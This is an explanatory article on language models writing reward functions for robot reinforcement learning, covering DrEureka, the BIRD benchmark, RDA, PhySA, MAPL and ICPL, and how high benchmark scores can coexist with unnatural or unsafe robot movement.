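A search over candidate reward functions may discard even a well-written penalty. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a robot can often raise its simulated score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that ranks reward functions by that score therefore tends to favour those without safety terms such as a torque penalty.

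Suppose eight of 16 candidate rewards include a torque penalty, and the penalty lowers the task score by one standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring reward will lack the penalty about 88% of the time. The search will therefore usually discard the penalty, even if the language model can state that people dislike overheated motors.

To address this, the team asked for safety in the prompt. In their shorter prompt, they asked only that a four-legged Unitree Go1 run forward at 2 metres per second. In the longer one, they added several requests, each of which has a counterpart in the reward GPT-4 produced. That reward is the product of five factors.

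| Wish in the prompt | Factor in the reward |
|---|---|
| Run at 2 m/s | exp(−speed error) |
| Keep the torso near 0.34 m | exp(−5 × height error) |
| Keep the body level | exp(−5 × orientation error) |
| Avoid the joints' limits | 0 if any joint is past its limit, otherwise 1 |
| Move smoothly, with little change in action | exp(−0.1 × change in action) |

GPT-4 chose how to weigh different errors against each other. Being 10 centimetres too high or low cuts the reward by 39%, as much as a speed error of 0.5 metres per second. But GPT-4 added no term for torque, foot slip or noise, none of which the prompt mentioned. For another task, balancing on a yoga ball, the team's prompt even suggested a scale for a torque penalty.

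The safety terms mattered on the real robot. A policy from the original Eureka method did not move forward, while the best policy from the new method ran at 1.83 metres per second. The new method also varied friction, mass and other physical properties during training, which helps policies cope with real hardware. Without that variation, its reward still produced a policy that ran at 1.21 metres per second, so the reward accounts for much of the improvement. In this case, the language model wrote a workable formula for wishes that people had given it.

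### Six methods and 30 design choices

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the benchmark BIRD to compare such systems under equal conditions. The paper tested six methods on 21 simulated tasks, including opening drawers, walking and assisting patients. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote every reward. Five methods tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four policies in total.

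The methods differ mainly in how they choose which reward to revise. Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve and R\* rank candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success measure. CARD revises one reward at a time without ranking. Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses a vision-language model to rate frames from a video of each policy.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and RDA on the fourth, HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat the rest. The BIRD team then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, using three of the methods and nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

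- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

None of the four gives the language model any information about how a robot should move. Tips on reward engineering and an analysis of the robot's behaviour gave no clear benefit. However, the team measured benefit by benchmark score, so a choice that made movement gentler without raising the score would have looked useless.

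Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted coefficients. The coding agent in Khandelwal and Gupta's record also used runs to retune weights.

The team also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the benchmark's. The policies improved over five rounds, but the distance rose slightly, by at most 0.06. So if the first draft of a reward leaves out a preference, more rounds of the same feedback are unlikely to add it.

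### High scores and strange movement

To check what the scores meant, two members of the BIRD team rated 257 clips of trained policies for completion and, in most cases, for naturalness (whether the robot did the task the way they expected). They did not know which method produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

On clips that both people rated, the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion (24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips), where 1 would mean that they put the clips in the same order. With so few clips, a rough 95% interval for the naturalness correlation runs from 0.1 to 0.8, so the gap could be partly chance. But the raters were also less consistent with themselves about naturalness. When they saw a clip again, they repeated their naturalness rating 62% of the time and their completion rating 84% of the time.

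Agreement depended on the kind of robot. On HumanoidBench, where a humanoid had to walk or crawl, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero. Raters were highly confident in all 73, compared with only 60% of their naturalness ratings for the robot-arm tasks and 47% for the tasks with patients. Most people know what walking looks like, but few have a firm idea of how a mechanical arm should push a peg into a hole. A language model can't supply an unstated preference for such a task if people don't share one.

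Some of the zeros reflect failure at the task rather than an ugly way of doing it. The raters gave the humanoids an average completion score of 0.10 out of 1, so many of them had barely walked or crawled. Across all the robots, 75 clips were successful, meaning they scored at least 0.75 for completion. Of those, 11 (about one in seven) were clearly unnatural, scoring 0.25 or less for naturalness.

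One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That reward already includes contact-force terms, but they were not enough to make the touch gentle. A relevant human preference had also been written into a separate reward in the same benchmark, on which the policy scored poorly.

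### Was the learning method to blame?

The BIRD team showed that the high-scoring but unnatural humanoid policies were not flukes of trial-and-error learning, which often finds odd solutions. Its two hand-scripted policies, which involved no learning, earned comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

The fault therefore lies in the benchmark's reward. For walking, it multiplies scores for an upright, standing posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low control effort. It penalises effort, but the people who wrote it also left unstated which way the robot should face and whether its feet should alternate.

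This also limits what we can learn about language models from the benchmark. A candidate reward that penalized hopping would gain nothing in a ranking by this score, and would rank lower if the penalty slowed learning. A low naturalness rating shows that the whole system failed to produce natural movement, but Claude Opus 5 may have written the relevant term and the search discarded it.

The BIRD paper hypothesizes that stronger reward-writing systems will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. This fits the selection problem that *DrEureka* describes.

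### Giving the judge more to go on

Feedback from video can lead to new reward terms instead of new coefficients. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (RDA; Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package. With RDA's early policy, the robot delivered the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 judged the video, identified the weak hand contact and revised the reward to multiply the points for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with one hand or none earned nothing.

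On four humanoid tasks, another language model rated how well the robot's behaviour matched the instructions. RDA averaged 0.70 out of 1 and Eureka averaged 0.47, although Eureka succeeded slightly more often. This comparison covers only stated preferences, because the instructions already included keeping contact and pushing.

Video also hides much of what determines success on some tasks. In the BIRD study, human completion ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with benchmark scores on the robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the tasks with patients, where success depends on contact force. The vision-language judge was especially inaccurate on the policies that scored highest on the benchmark, where its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The differences are tentative, but they suggest that the judge's guidance gets worse as the policies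 improve.

The BIRD team proposes giving the judge the measurements it needs, such as speed for a running task. For the itch-scratching arm, a designer could give the judge the contact force and the limits that an international standard sets for contact between robots and people. The judge would also need instructions to consider the force in its rating. One of the team's methods gave its judge simulator data but asked it to rate completion, and the resulting policies were still not consistently natural.

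A model used as a judge can also prefer the wrong qualities. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) asked four vision-language models to rate how a simulated humanoid's movement looked. All four gave higher scores to clips with greater joint acceleration, with an average correlation of 0.66. *PhySA* suggests that the models interpret large, energetic movements as confidence. Still frames can't show acceleration directly, so a designer who wants smooth motion has to calculate acceleration from the simulator.

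Training with the visual score alone raised joint acceleration by 136%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the system updated the score only every 200,000 steps and added the same amount to every step in between. The score could therefore reward the robot for staying up but not for any particular movement. When the team also used physical penalties, removing the score made no measurable difference.

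Another option is to ask about each preference separately. *MAPL* (2026) has a language model compare robots' attempts on several objectives and combines the answers into a reward. If smoothness is one of the objectives, a lively gait that looks good overall is still judged on its jerkiness, but someone has to include smoothness as an objective first.

### Letting people choose between videos

People can often recognize a preference they would not have thought to list. In-context preference learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability. In each round, a language model writes six reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and a person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The language model then compares the code behind the two choices and writes six new reward functions. It learns from the choices in its prompt, without a reward network like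 the one Jian and colleagues trained.

With simulated choices on a humanoid running task, ICPL scored 9.2 after 49 comparisons. The best of three methods that learn a reward network from scratch reached 6.2 after 15,000. ICPL's 49 comparisons cover five rounds and a final choice among the five winners. Each round takes nine comparisons, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest, and the final choice takes four.

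In the most relevant test, the task was to make a humanoid robot jump "like a real human". Without human guidance, the robot usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if it only has to leave the ground. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to one learned from rewards written without human feedback.

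The task description asked for a human-like jump but did not explain what that involved. The volunteer's choices led to jumps that used both legs, and automatic scoring by height would have eliminated the first video that showed this. Only two volunteers worked on this task, so the result may depend on their patience and eye for movement.

People can also describe what they dislike. Ma and colleagues had a person give Eureka written feedback on how a simulated humanoid ran. The humanoid trained with this feedback ran a little slower than the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, but its gait was more stable and most of the 20 viewers preferred it. Their preference is evidence of a trade-off that the speed score could not measure.

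Both approaches need people's time. In ICPL, volunteers waited several hours between rounds while new policies trained. They also had to be able to see on video how the policies' behavior differed. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people could not tell whether it was obeying. A volunteer comparing clips of the itch-scratching arm could have the same difficulty, since a hard press and a light touch may look alike.
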